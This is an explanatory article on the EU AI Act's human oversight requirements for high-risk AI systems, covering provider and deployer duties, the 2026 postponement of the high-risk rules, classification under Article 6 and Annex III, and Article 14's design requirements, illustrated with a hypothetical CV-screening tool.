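# Human oversight of high-risk AI: the EU AI Act's requirements, voluntary frameworks and company policies

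## What human oversight is, who owes it and from when

Human oversight of an AI system is supervision, while the system is in use, by people who can understand, monitor, override and stop it. For example, a retail chain might receive 1,000 applications for store manager jobs and use a vendor's software to read the CVs. The software recommends 200 applicants for interview and 800 for rejection. A recruiter sees each recommendation beside the CV and can change it. In 100 cases, a recruiter who read the file carefully would disagree with the software, which has recommended rejecting 80 people who deserve an interview and interviewing 20 who do not. The recruiter's job is to catch those 100 errors and to notice any broader fault, such as the software marking down everyone with a gap in employment.

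The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, legally requires such oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts CVs for recruiters. EU lawmakers postponed the requirement in July 2026, and for software like the retailer's it will start to apply on 2 December 2027.

### Systems, providers and deployers

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. According to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the Act, this includes systems that reason from rules and facts supplied by human experts, not only those that use machine learning. An AI model becomes part of a system only when someone adds further components, such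 as a user interface.

The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. People who use AI privately, outside their work, are not deployers. In the hiring case, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer had built the software for its own recruiters, it would be both, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use. The law firm Cooley points out that the Act also applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there or if people in the EU use the output.

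The Act classifies AI by the harm its use could cause, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview distinguishes four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The newest ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. High-risk systems, the second level, are legal but must meet strict requirements. The third level includes chatbots and deepfake generators, which mainly carry disclosure duties. The Act places no obligations on the remaining systems, which an estimate from the time of the original proposal put at 85% of all AI systems.

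A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, regulated under the laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Software in a surgical robot is an example. It may also have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and access to credit. Both categories have conditions and exceptions.

The provider and the deployer each owe a share of the oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to decide before the system goes on sale which oversight measures to build in and which to leave to the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article puts a duty on the recruiter personally.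 When she misses errors, the first place to look is the vendor's design if the screen hides the CV, or the retailer's staffing if she has only twenty seconds for each file. Article 14 also treats oversight as a safeguard against risks that persist after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so a provider cannot rely on an attentive recruiter instead of making its software accurate.

### In the loop, on the loop, and overseeing

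People often call human oversight keeping a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers several different arrangements. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, which the paper compares to a gate, the process stops, because no decision can take effect without that person's contribution. With a human on the loop, which it compares to a switch, the decision takes effect anyway, although the person could have prevented or changed it.

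The recruiter is in the loop if the retailer's software cannot send a rejection until she clicks "approve". She is on the loop if it sends all 800 rejections at midnight unless she stops them, though her screen may look much the same. An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts the two arrangements on neighbouring steps. On one, the computer acts if a human approves, and on the other, the human has a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux think the scale overlooks a difference in kind. The difference matters when the recruiter is ill, because the first arrangement then produces a backlog, while the second sends 800 rejections that nobody has looked at.

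A person on the loop need not watch the system live. Baum and Laux also count someone who audits its decisions every week, and someone who sets limits in advance on what it may do and revises them with experience. Both protect the individual applicant less than live monitoring does. A weekly audit may lead the vendor to correct the software, but by then the 80 people it wrongly turned away have received their rejection letters. If the retailer holds the letters until the audit is over, the auditor can still stop the wrongful rejections, and that matters more than how many days the audit takes.

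Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and well placed to do so, in order to reduce the risks substantially, so neither position amounts to oversight by itself. A recruiter who clicks "approve" 1,000 times without opening a CV is in the loop for every decision, but she isn't overseeing the system, and all 100 wrong recommendations go out with her approval. This failing is common because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system recommends, which Article 14 mentions by name. Someone can also oversee a system without being in the loop for each decision. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides on pay rises, where the overseer examines no individual decision and checks only that the results as a whole stay within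 a set level of parity.

Baum and Laux go further and hold that oversight is always on the loop. They propose this as clearer terminology, not as an interpretation of the Act's own terms. The Act does not separate oversight from decision-making so neatly. Article 14 gives particular weight to systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, where the decision-maker and the overseer will often be the same person. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, which makes their confirmation a gate. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they see a conflict because she is then checking a process she takes part in. One remedy they suggest is to have someone independent of the recruiters review the pattern of decisions as a second layer of oversight.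 They leave open how large a reduction in risk counts as "substantial", and there is no agreed measure of "safe enough" that would settle the question.

A developer's supervision of its own models is a different activity, though it is also often called human oversight. McClune's opinion piece *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (2026) illustrates the overseer's job with the hundreds of contractors who read users' prompts and grade the answers of OpenAI's models. Several of them lost the work because they had let AI do the grading, according to a September 2026 report by the news site 404 Media. This is a fair warning about how high volume affects human checkers, but the graders shape a model's future behaviour and have no power to stop a retailer's rejection letter. Article 14 concerns a high-risk system while it is in use. A model developer that sells such a system itself has the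 same duty as any other provider.

### From ethics guidelines to a regulation

The requirement for human oversight began as non-binding advice. In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which listed "human agency and oversight" as the first of seven requirements. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, issued its AI Principles the same year. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* names those principles as a starting point for the idea that oversight is critical to governing AI.

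In April 2021 the Commission turned the advice into a proposed regulation with a separate article on human oversight. The Council, which represents the member states, settled its position in December 2022 and the European Parliament in June 2023, and the two reached an informal agreement in December 2023. According to the chronology at europeansources.info, they signed the Act on 13 June 2024, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Regulators around the world were also writing rules for AI at the time, but *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, by the legal scholar Smuha, observes that most of what they produced was ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations.

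### The dates as they now stand

The Act's rules apply in stages over several years after its entry into force, and the duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 27 July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, together with the duties of their providers and deployers, including Article 26.

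| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of a use in Annex III (recruitment, credit scoring) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as a product or safety component under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| Older components of certain large EU databases and IT systems | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2030 |

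In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of a regulation, the European Union attributes the new date to late technical standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national supervisory authorities. It argues that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs by more than the date was worth. The late standards matter because a company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated by its research service in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems,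 came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

This explains the delay for providers better than for deployers. A vendor has some reason to wait for a standard before it redesigns its software, but a retailer doesn't need one to give a recruiter more time and the authority to disagree with a ranking. However, the retailer depends on the vendor for instructions and a usable interface, which is an argument for starting the two duties together.

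### Systems already on the market

The postponement also enlarged the stock of systems that escape the duties. The artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page prints the old wording beside the new. Under the old text, the Act left alone high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before 2 August 2026, unless their design changed significantly afterwards. The amended text ties the cut-off to the new starting dates. A recruitment tool that a vendor first sells in the EU in early 2027 would have had to comply from its first day under the old rule. Now it stays outside until the vendor makes a significant change to its design. (The European Commission's list of questions and answers still carries the old cut-off.)

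The relevant date is when the first unit went on the market. Under the Omnibus recitals, once one unit of a type and model is lawfully on the market, the provider may keep supplying others without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. On that reading, the retailer could buy the 2027 tool in 2029 and still owe no oversight under the Act.

How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a "significant change". A recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces equates the term in substance with "substantial modification". Article 3 defines that as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition fits older systems badly because many of them never went through such an assessment. Vendors update software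 often, so a hiring tool may lose its exemption fairly soon, but it is uncertain which updates would count as significant changes.

Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes, so their exemption is temporary. Cooley gives 2030 as the deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities. That seems too generous, because the Act sets this deadline in a paragraph about systems already on the market. A benefits agency that buys a newly launched Annex III system in 2028 should expect the ordinary date to apply. The bans on prohibited practices apply to both old and new systems.

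### Law, voluntary framework and company policy

A duty to oversee AI can also come from a voluntary framework or a company policy. A voluntary framework is guidance or a standard from a government or standards body that organisations are not legally required to follow, such as the 2019 guidelines. The Commission also runs the AI Pact, which invites companies to meet the Act's key obligations before they have to. Providers of systems outside the high-risk category can sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. A company oversight policy is a rule that a company sets for its own staff, products or customers. For instance, the retailer might require recruiters to open a CV before confirming a rejection.

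The AI Act, a voluntary framework and a company policy can all contain the same oversight requirement, but they differ in who can enforce it. Public authorities will be able to enforce Articles 14 and 26 of the Act once they apply. The retailer decides how far to follow a framework, unless a contract or another law makes it compulsory, and its managers can change company policy whenever they like. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require the retailer to have anyone check the 1,000 recommendations. Other laws, especially data protection law, may still require a person to take part in some of the decisions. Otherwise, the retailer decides whether its recruiter opens the CVs.

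## Deciding whether a system is high-risk

Article 6 of the AI Act contains the test for a high-risk system, and only systems that meet it need the oversight described in Articles 14 and 26. The provider applies the test itself before it markets the system, and national market surveillance authorities can check the result. The questions come in this order:

1. Is it an AI system at all?
2. Is it a product regulated under Annex I, or a safety component of one, and does that product need a third-party assessment?
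3. Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III?
4. If so, is its task minor enough for an exception under Article 6(3)?
5. Does it profile people, which rules the exception out?

The main guide to these questions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. Duball (2026), in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, reports that they were due in February. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but supervisors will probably start from them. The Commission took comments until 23 July and, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post, has promised a final version by the end of the year. None appears to have come out by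 early December 2026, so the examples below could still change.

A hypothetical employer, larger than the retail chain described earlier, illustrates the test. It receives 6,000 job applications a month. An AI tool recommends rejecting 4,500 of them, and 225 of those recommendations (5%) are wrong, meaning that a recruiter who read the file carefully would have kept the applicant in. Recruiters make the final decisions. The tool might be software sold for ranking candidates or a general chatbot that a recruiter asks to rank them. In a third version, the software only converts CVs into a common file format and the recruiters do all the sorting.

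The classification depends on what a system is for, not on its error rate. Ranking software that got all 4,500 rejections right would be just as high-risk.

### AI systems and regulated products

Most software that scores or ranks applicants meets the definition of an AI system, which depends on whether the software infers how to produce its output. The European Commission points out in the draft that some automated decision-making systems don't meet it. An online form that rejects everyone who ticks "no" beside a question about work permits probably doesn't, because it follows a fixed rule and infers nothing. The AI Act would then not require anyone to oversee the form, even if it rejected more people than the ranking software does.

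Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is either a product covered by these laws or a safety component of one, and if the product also needs a conformity assessment by a third party, meaning a body independent of the manufacturer.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the same Digital Omnibus that postponed the high-risk duties, tightened both conditions. A safety component is now one intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. In a lift, AI that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component, while AI that shortens waiting times normally would not. A product also fails the assessment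 condition if it needs third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, warns that the draft guidelines interpret the assessment condition broadly, so it covers more AI in regulated products than businesses may have assumed. However, high-risk AI does not always need to be assessed by an outside body. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The European Union kept that option for products containing high-risk AI, provided the manufacturer also follows standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Most of those standards are unfinished, so the option is of little use for now.

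The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery law that reflect the Act's design requirements, including human oversight (Article 14). The provisions to carry over do not include Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people. A factory could therefore receive a robot with well-designed controls and have no duty under the AI Act to appoint a competent person to use them. For other Annex I products, the Commission may limit Article 14 where the product's own law protects people at least as well.

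### Uses listed in Annex III

Hiring software is not a regulated product, so its classification depends on the eight areas of Annex III.

| Area | Example of a listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by comparing faces with a database |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the supply of electricity |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding who gets into a university |
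| Employment | Filtering job applications and evaluating candidates |
| Essential private and public services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges |

Only the uses named in Annex III are high-risk, and the European Commission can add or remove uses. In the draft, the Commission considers many borderline cases in hiring. Software that chooses which social media users see a job advertisement is high-risk because it affects who finds out about the job, but software that places general advertisements presenting the company as a good employer is not. Software that suggests improvements to a CV is not high-risk if only the applicant sees the suggestions, although it may well affect who gets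 an interview. An employment agency's software for matching candidates to vacancies is high-risk, while similar software that a jobseeker uses to find suitable openings is not. The Commission excludes the CV software and the jobseeker's software because the applicant controls them and uses them outside the employer's selection process.

The intended purpose is the use for which the provider means the system, judged from its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A system can therefore be high-risk before anyone has used it. In the draft, the European Commission tries to prevent vendors from selling a flexible tool and simply disclaiming its high-risk uses. If a vendor presents its system as suitable for all kinds of work and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes them, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms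 of service is not enough if the rest of the presentation contradicts it, for example if the terms forbid recruitment but the vendor's website shows the product shortlisting applicants.

In the European Commission's view, giving recruiters the last word on every application does not take the employer's software out of the high-risk class, because a human reviewer does not change what the system is for. The Commission gives an example almost identical to the invented employer's ranking software. Recruiters can review and override the rankings, but the software is high-risk because the rankings remain a primary input to the decision. The reviewer's role can matter only as evidence that the software's own task is minor. If adding a reviewer did take a system out of the class, assigning someone to oversee it would end the legal duty to oversee it.

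Splitting the software into modules does not exempt it either. Suppose one module extracts skills from each CV, another compares them with the job description and another sorts the results. The extraction module might qualify for an exception on its own, but under the draft, all three form a single high-risk system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. The same applies to AI agents that carry out linked actions towards a high-risk purpose. A component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into or structure the outputs that influence the decision.

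### The exception for minor tasks

Article 6(3) allows the provider of an Annex III system to treat it as not high-risk if the system is meant for any one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents or finding duplicates
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a finished text
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it
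- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files

The exception is not available for Annex I systems.

Most of the European Commission's examples distinguish handling information from judging it. Software that files visa documents in fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" can qualify for the exemption from high-risk status, but not if it marks some documents as less useful or hides them. Software that checks a finished report may flag contradictions, but it may not produce a substantially different conclusion. A system that detects patterns must look back at completed decisions, so it does not qualify if it derives criteria from them and proposes a new assessment. An AI assistant for benefits officers may supply the relevant legal provisions as preparation, but it may not recommend what to do about a particular claimant.

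The exception can cover some products of a given type but not others. Software that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen performs a narrow procedural task. If the software chooses the qualifications itself, it influences who can get the job, so the exception no longer applies.

### Profiling

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, however minor its task. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, finances or reliability. The European Commission gives the example of grouping people by age or height, which is not necessarily profiling because it may involve no prediction or judgement. In another of its examples, customs software that assesses the risk of shipments from container numbers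 and routes does not profile anyone.

This rule settles most recruitment cases. Software that judges applicants from their CVs evaluates them as individuals, so its provider can't rely on the exception even if the judgement is a small step in the process.

The rule also protects recruiters. The draft exempts a system that audits past hiring decisions for bias using anonymised data, but not one that looks for unusual decisions by evaluating the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made them. Software that an employer uses to find out which overseers approve recommendations too quickly could itself be high-risk and need human oversight, because Annex III also lists the monitoring and evaluation of workers' performance.

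### How narrow the exception should be

It is debatable whether a task must also have no real influence on the outcome. Article 6(3) requires only one of the four conditions, and the European Commission accepts that a system meeting one may qualify for the exception even though some risks remain. But the Commission also wants the conditions interpreted narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and in line with the principle that the system should not materially influence the decision. A provider can object that this adds a second requirement when meeting one condition should be enough. The Commission's best answer is in recital 53 of the Act, which explains the exceptions on the grounds that such tasks do not usually affect the substance of a decision. On that view, a task that does affect the substance does not count as "narrow" or "preparatory" in the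 first place.

Lawyers who advise businesses have reacted differently to the draft. Osborne Clarke warns that the exception could be narrower than many providers expect. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) calls the draft the "rigorous interpretive guidance industry has been asking for".

Parts of the draft look lenient from an applicant's point of view. The European Commission exempts software that extracts information from CVs into a searchable database for recruiters, reasoning that it has no material impact on selection. But if the software fails to extract a forklift licence from a badly formatted CV, a recruiter who searches for that licence will never see the applicant. The applicant then loses the chance of an interview even though the software did not assess anyone. A test based on influence over selection would treat this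 software more strictly than one based on the type of task, and the draft contains elements of both.

### What the provider must record

A provider that relies on the exception must document its assessment before it markets the system or puts it into service. Under the draft, the document should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in a public EU database.

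The European Union kept this registration in the Omnibus but shortened the entry. One of the two items it deleted was a short summary of the provider's grounds for treating the system as not high-risk. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. The entry will show which condition the provider relies on, but deployers will have to ask the provider for its reasons. National authorities can demand the full assessment, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

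If the vendor's assessment is correct, the exception removes the deployer's high-risk duties as well as the provider's, so the employer does not have to appoint an overseer under Article 26. Nobody outside the vendor's company has to approve the assessment first.

### Three versions of the hiring tool

The software sold for ranking candidates is high-risk because evaluating candidates is a listed use, ranking them is more than a procedural or preparatory task, and the software profiles applicants. Its vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Once the duties apply, both must help ensure that someone can catch the 225 wrong rejections.

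The file converter is also used in recruitment, but the European Commission gives format conversion as an example of a preparatory task, and it also fits the description of a narrow procedural task. The converter makes no judgement about applicants, so it does not profile them. If it counts as an AI system at all, the vendor can document the exception and register the software. The AI Act does not cover the 225 wrong rejections that the recruiters may still make themselves. However, if the employer connects the converter to ranking software, the two may form a single high-risk system.

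The chatbot is harder to classify because its vendor did not build it specifically for hiring. If the vendor promotes it for every kind of office work without consistently excluding recruitment, it is high-risk from the start under the European Commission's approach. The vendor is then the provider, and the employer is only a deployer.

The result is different if the vendor has clearly excluded recruitment in its usage policy and everything else it publishes. The chatbot is then not high-risk when the employer gets it, and Article 25 comes into play. Under that article, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

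- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

An employer that uses the chatbot to rank its 6,000 applicants does the last of these, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then satisfy Article 14 and the other design requirements, even though it has probably never seen the software's inner workings.

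The original vendor would normally have to help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. But under the EU AI Act, the vendor does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that becomes a provider because of this exclusion can therefore also lose the vendor's help.

It is less certain how much use amounts to a change of purpose. A recruiter who pastes three CVs into the chatbot against company rules may only be misusing it. An employer that runs every application through a standard ranking prompt has given the chatbot a new purpose in the ordinary sense. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify the threshold. Until then, an employer that does not want a provider's duties should either keep its recruiters from ranking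 people with a general chatbot or buy software whose vendor accepts responsibility for that use.

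## Building a system that people can oversee

The first four paragraphs of Article 14 set out what the provider, normally the vendor in the hiring example, must build. The Digital Omnibus did not change their wording, as the European Commission's consolidated text shows.

### Effective oversight during use

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively". In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In the least demanding form of oversight, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In a more demanding form, the person also catches wrong outputs. In the most demanding form, the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

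The ranking software makes its 225 wrong recommendations a month while it appears to be working normally, so a recruiter who steps in only when it crashes would miss them all. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as requiring a person who is able to override the system, so having someone sit at the screen is not enough.

Article 14(2) concerns risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other safeguards are applied. It covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as proper use. For example, a vendor can foresee that a busy recruiter will try to confirm a whole page of rejections at once. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), a set of guiding questions for recruitment software built on language models, gives the example of an employer using software meant for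 screening engineers to choose executives.

### Measures built in and measures left to the deployer

Article 14(3) lets the provider use oversight measures built into the system, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The vendor of a CV-screening system could, for instance, block every rejection until a recruiter has opened the CV. It could also tell the employer to have a second recruiter check a sample of rejections each week.

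Sources disagree on whether the employer must then follow that advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency says in its non-binding guide to Article 14 that the provider supplies the measures and the deployer must implement them (AESIA, 2025). Deployers have to follow the instructions for use and appoint competent overseers, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that these duties do not clearly oblige anyone to set up a complex oversight mechanism.

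AESIA's reading fits the article's purpose better, because a measure that nobody has to carry out reduces no risk. But a cautious vendor would not rely on that reading. If applicants would be unsafe without a particular check, the vendor should build it into the software where possible.

### The abilities an overseer needs

Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do. For each, a vendor can produce something that looks right in a sales demonstration but does little to help the recruiter.

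The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. Well-designed CV-screening software shows recruiters which CVs it handles badly and alerts them when the pattern of its recommendations changes, for example when it begins to reject almost everyone with a foreign degree. An 80-page technical manual and a dashboard counting the CVs processed each hour won't reveal such a change. The alert should also reach someone who sees the results for all applicants, because a recruiter working through single files may never notice a trend. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight and treat it as a separate layer from correcting individual outputs.

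The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. A line under every recommendation saying that AI can make mistakes is easy to ignore. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether people notice. In its example of a smart insulin pump, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must spot the error, mark it and enter the correct dose. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real mistake. This part of Article 14 requires only awareness, but a recruiter who knows about automation bias can still miss errors. The vendor therefore needs such tests to find out whether oversight is effective, as Article 14(1) requires.

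To interpret an output correctly, a recruiter needs to know what it is based on. A match score of 71.4 looks precise but doesn't show why the candidate received it. A fluent explanation can be worse, because a language model can write a plausible justification that has little to do with how the software reached the score. Punzi and colleagues ask providers how they check that an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. A more useful screen links each finding to a passage in the CV and shows what would have changed the result, such as two more years of managing staff. It also shows near-identical scores as a tie.

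The fourth ability is to decide against using the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In the hiring example, a recruiter disregards a recommendation by judging the file without it, overrides it by inviting someone the software would reject, and reverses it by reopening an application after the rejection. A working override changes what happens to the applicant and stays in force until a person changes it. An "I disagree" button that records the recruiter's objection while the rejection letter still goes out doesn't meet this standard, and neither does an override that is lost when the software recalculates its ranking overnight.

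### Stopping in a safe state

The fifth ability is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The safe state matters because switching a system off can endanger people who depend on it at that moment.

A manufacturer has to work out in advance which state is safe for its system to stop in, and this can depend on the situation. For example, if the software goes wrong in an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose throughout the day and the patient switches the whole pump off, the insulin stops too, and someone with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours. A safer stop would turn off the automatic adjustments, return the pump to a fixed rate set by a doctor and sound an alarm. If the patient's blood sugar is already low, though, even that rate may be too high, and the pump should pause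 delivery for a while. Similarly, an industrial robot holding a heavy part might drop it if someone cut the power.

AESIA recommends that every high-risk system have a means of immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for restoring the process it supported. For the ranking software, the plan has to cover applications already in progress. If a recruiter stops the ranking but 2,000 rejection letters remain in the email queue, the harm continues. A safe stop would hold the letters, move the remaining applicants to manual review and mark every file processed since the fault began. Punzi and colleagues include a question about how the provider handles cases that the system processed before the halt.

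### How much room the wording leaves

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider must build measures into the system only "when technically feasible", and must give overseers the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

Gardhouse and colleagues call the article "relatively non-prescriptive" and worry about how much providers decide for themselves. Most high-risk systems need no outside approval before sale. Technical standards may also leave much to providers, because most members of the committee that writes them come from industry, and a standard can list ways to measure accuracy without saying how accurate a system must be. A vendor might therefore decide that a score alone is a "proportionate" explanation and sell the software without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

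*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) interprets the words more precisely by tying them to the provider's risk management. On this reading, a system need not wait for a person's approval if the remaining risk is acceptable without it. If an action is irreversible or affects fundamental rights so seriously that the remaining risk is unacceptable, the provider must make it possible for a person to intervene before the action is taken. A provider that leaves out an approval step would then have to use its risk assessment to justify the omission, which is a weak check because the provider also writes the assessment.

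In Article 14, "when technically feasible" applies only to measures built into the system. If the vendor cannot build one in, it can look for a measure that the deployer could carry out. The requirement of effective oversight in Article 14(1) has no feasibility exception, so the better reading is that a system nobody can oversee effectively does not meet it. A vendor could object that paragraph 4 explains how to implement paragraph 1, so "appropriate and proportionate" limits both.

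Article 14 has to be somewhat flexible because it covers both surgical robots and CV-screening software, and a fixed review time would suit neither. But it also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a vendor and a supervisor can agree on what it says and still disagree about whether catching 100 of the 225 wrong rejections is enough.

### Risk management, logs and instructions

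A provider can't choose sensible oversight measures without knowing what might go wrong. Article 9 requires it to identify and manage risks throughout the system's life, and Punzi and colleagues ask it to match each risk to an oversight measure. For example, if CV-screening software misreads unusual layouts, it could pass those CVs to a recruiter unscored. If it might mark down people with gaps in employment, someone should regularly compare their rejection rate with that of other applicants. A general promise that "a human reviews all decisions" doesn't include a specific measure for either risk.

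Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically. AESIA recommends logging both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. Without both entries, nobody can later tell whether the recruiters changed anything. Punzi and colleagues also suggest that providers consider recording the model version, the input, borderline cases such as an applicant just below the cut-off, and the time between the first warning of a risk and the decision to suspend the system.

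Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, and the oversight measures. In the instructions for the ranking software, the provider should tell recruiters that about one in 20 recommended rejections is wrong, and for which kinds of CV errors are most common. The guiding questions also cover how much work it takes to handle drops in accuracy, and whether the provider has checked with deployers that its guidance is workable.

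A vendor that builds on another company's language model may not have all this information. Punzi and colleagues point out that the model's developer has to give the vendor only high-level documentation, while the detailed account of training and design choices goes to the authorities. The Act provides for written agreements to supply the missing information, but a small vendor has little bargaining power. The vendor can still test the model from outside, for example by removing one item at a time from sample CVs and checking how the scores change. This can show that a hobby or a postcode affects the result, though it won't reveal how the model works.

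### Guidance and the draft standard

AESIA's guide, last revised in December 2025, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends having a person validate each action, even when there are many. It advises caution about letting the system act first and reviewing afterwards, because harm to someone's rights may be hard to undo. This is stricter than Nannini and colleagues' reading, under which the need for prior approval depends on the remaining risk. The two approaches would probably give the same result for rejection letters, but AESIA's would add many manual approvals to a task like sorting files into folders.

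The guide also lists 32 items of documentation for providers and deployers to prepare. Three quarters of them concern requirements, manuals and interfaces for other articles of the Act, so a company could assemble most of the list without learning whether its overseers catch errors. The forced error mode is the guide's most useful suggestion because it produces evidence of what overseers do.

The toolkit from Punzi and colleagues is more specific to hiring. They developed it with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and it contains 488 questions on Articles 9 to 15 and the technical documentation. Several would be useful to ask in a purchasing meeting, including whether the software can abstain when it is uncertain, who can stop it, and how it records overrides. However, the toolkit does not specify which answers are acceptable, and the researchers leave its empirical evaluation to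 future work.

More detailed requirements should come from prEN 18229-3, a draft European standard on human oversight. Human oversight was originally part of a broader draft that also covered logging and transparency. BSI, the British standards body, describes its *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* as primarily for organisations in any sector that market AI systems or put them into service. The German consultation, listed as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), ran from August to 7 October 2026. Two companion drafts had gone out for comment in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging.

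The full oversight draft is on sale, and DIN publishes its table of contents free. The headings include:

- the time available for a person to react, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible
- overload of overseers and conflicts
- retrospective review, intervention triggered by alerts, and continuous monitoring
- testing for automation bias, separately from awareness of it
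- functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, and for moving to a safe state
- limits on residual risk where the deployer is to carry out the oversight measures

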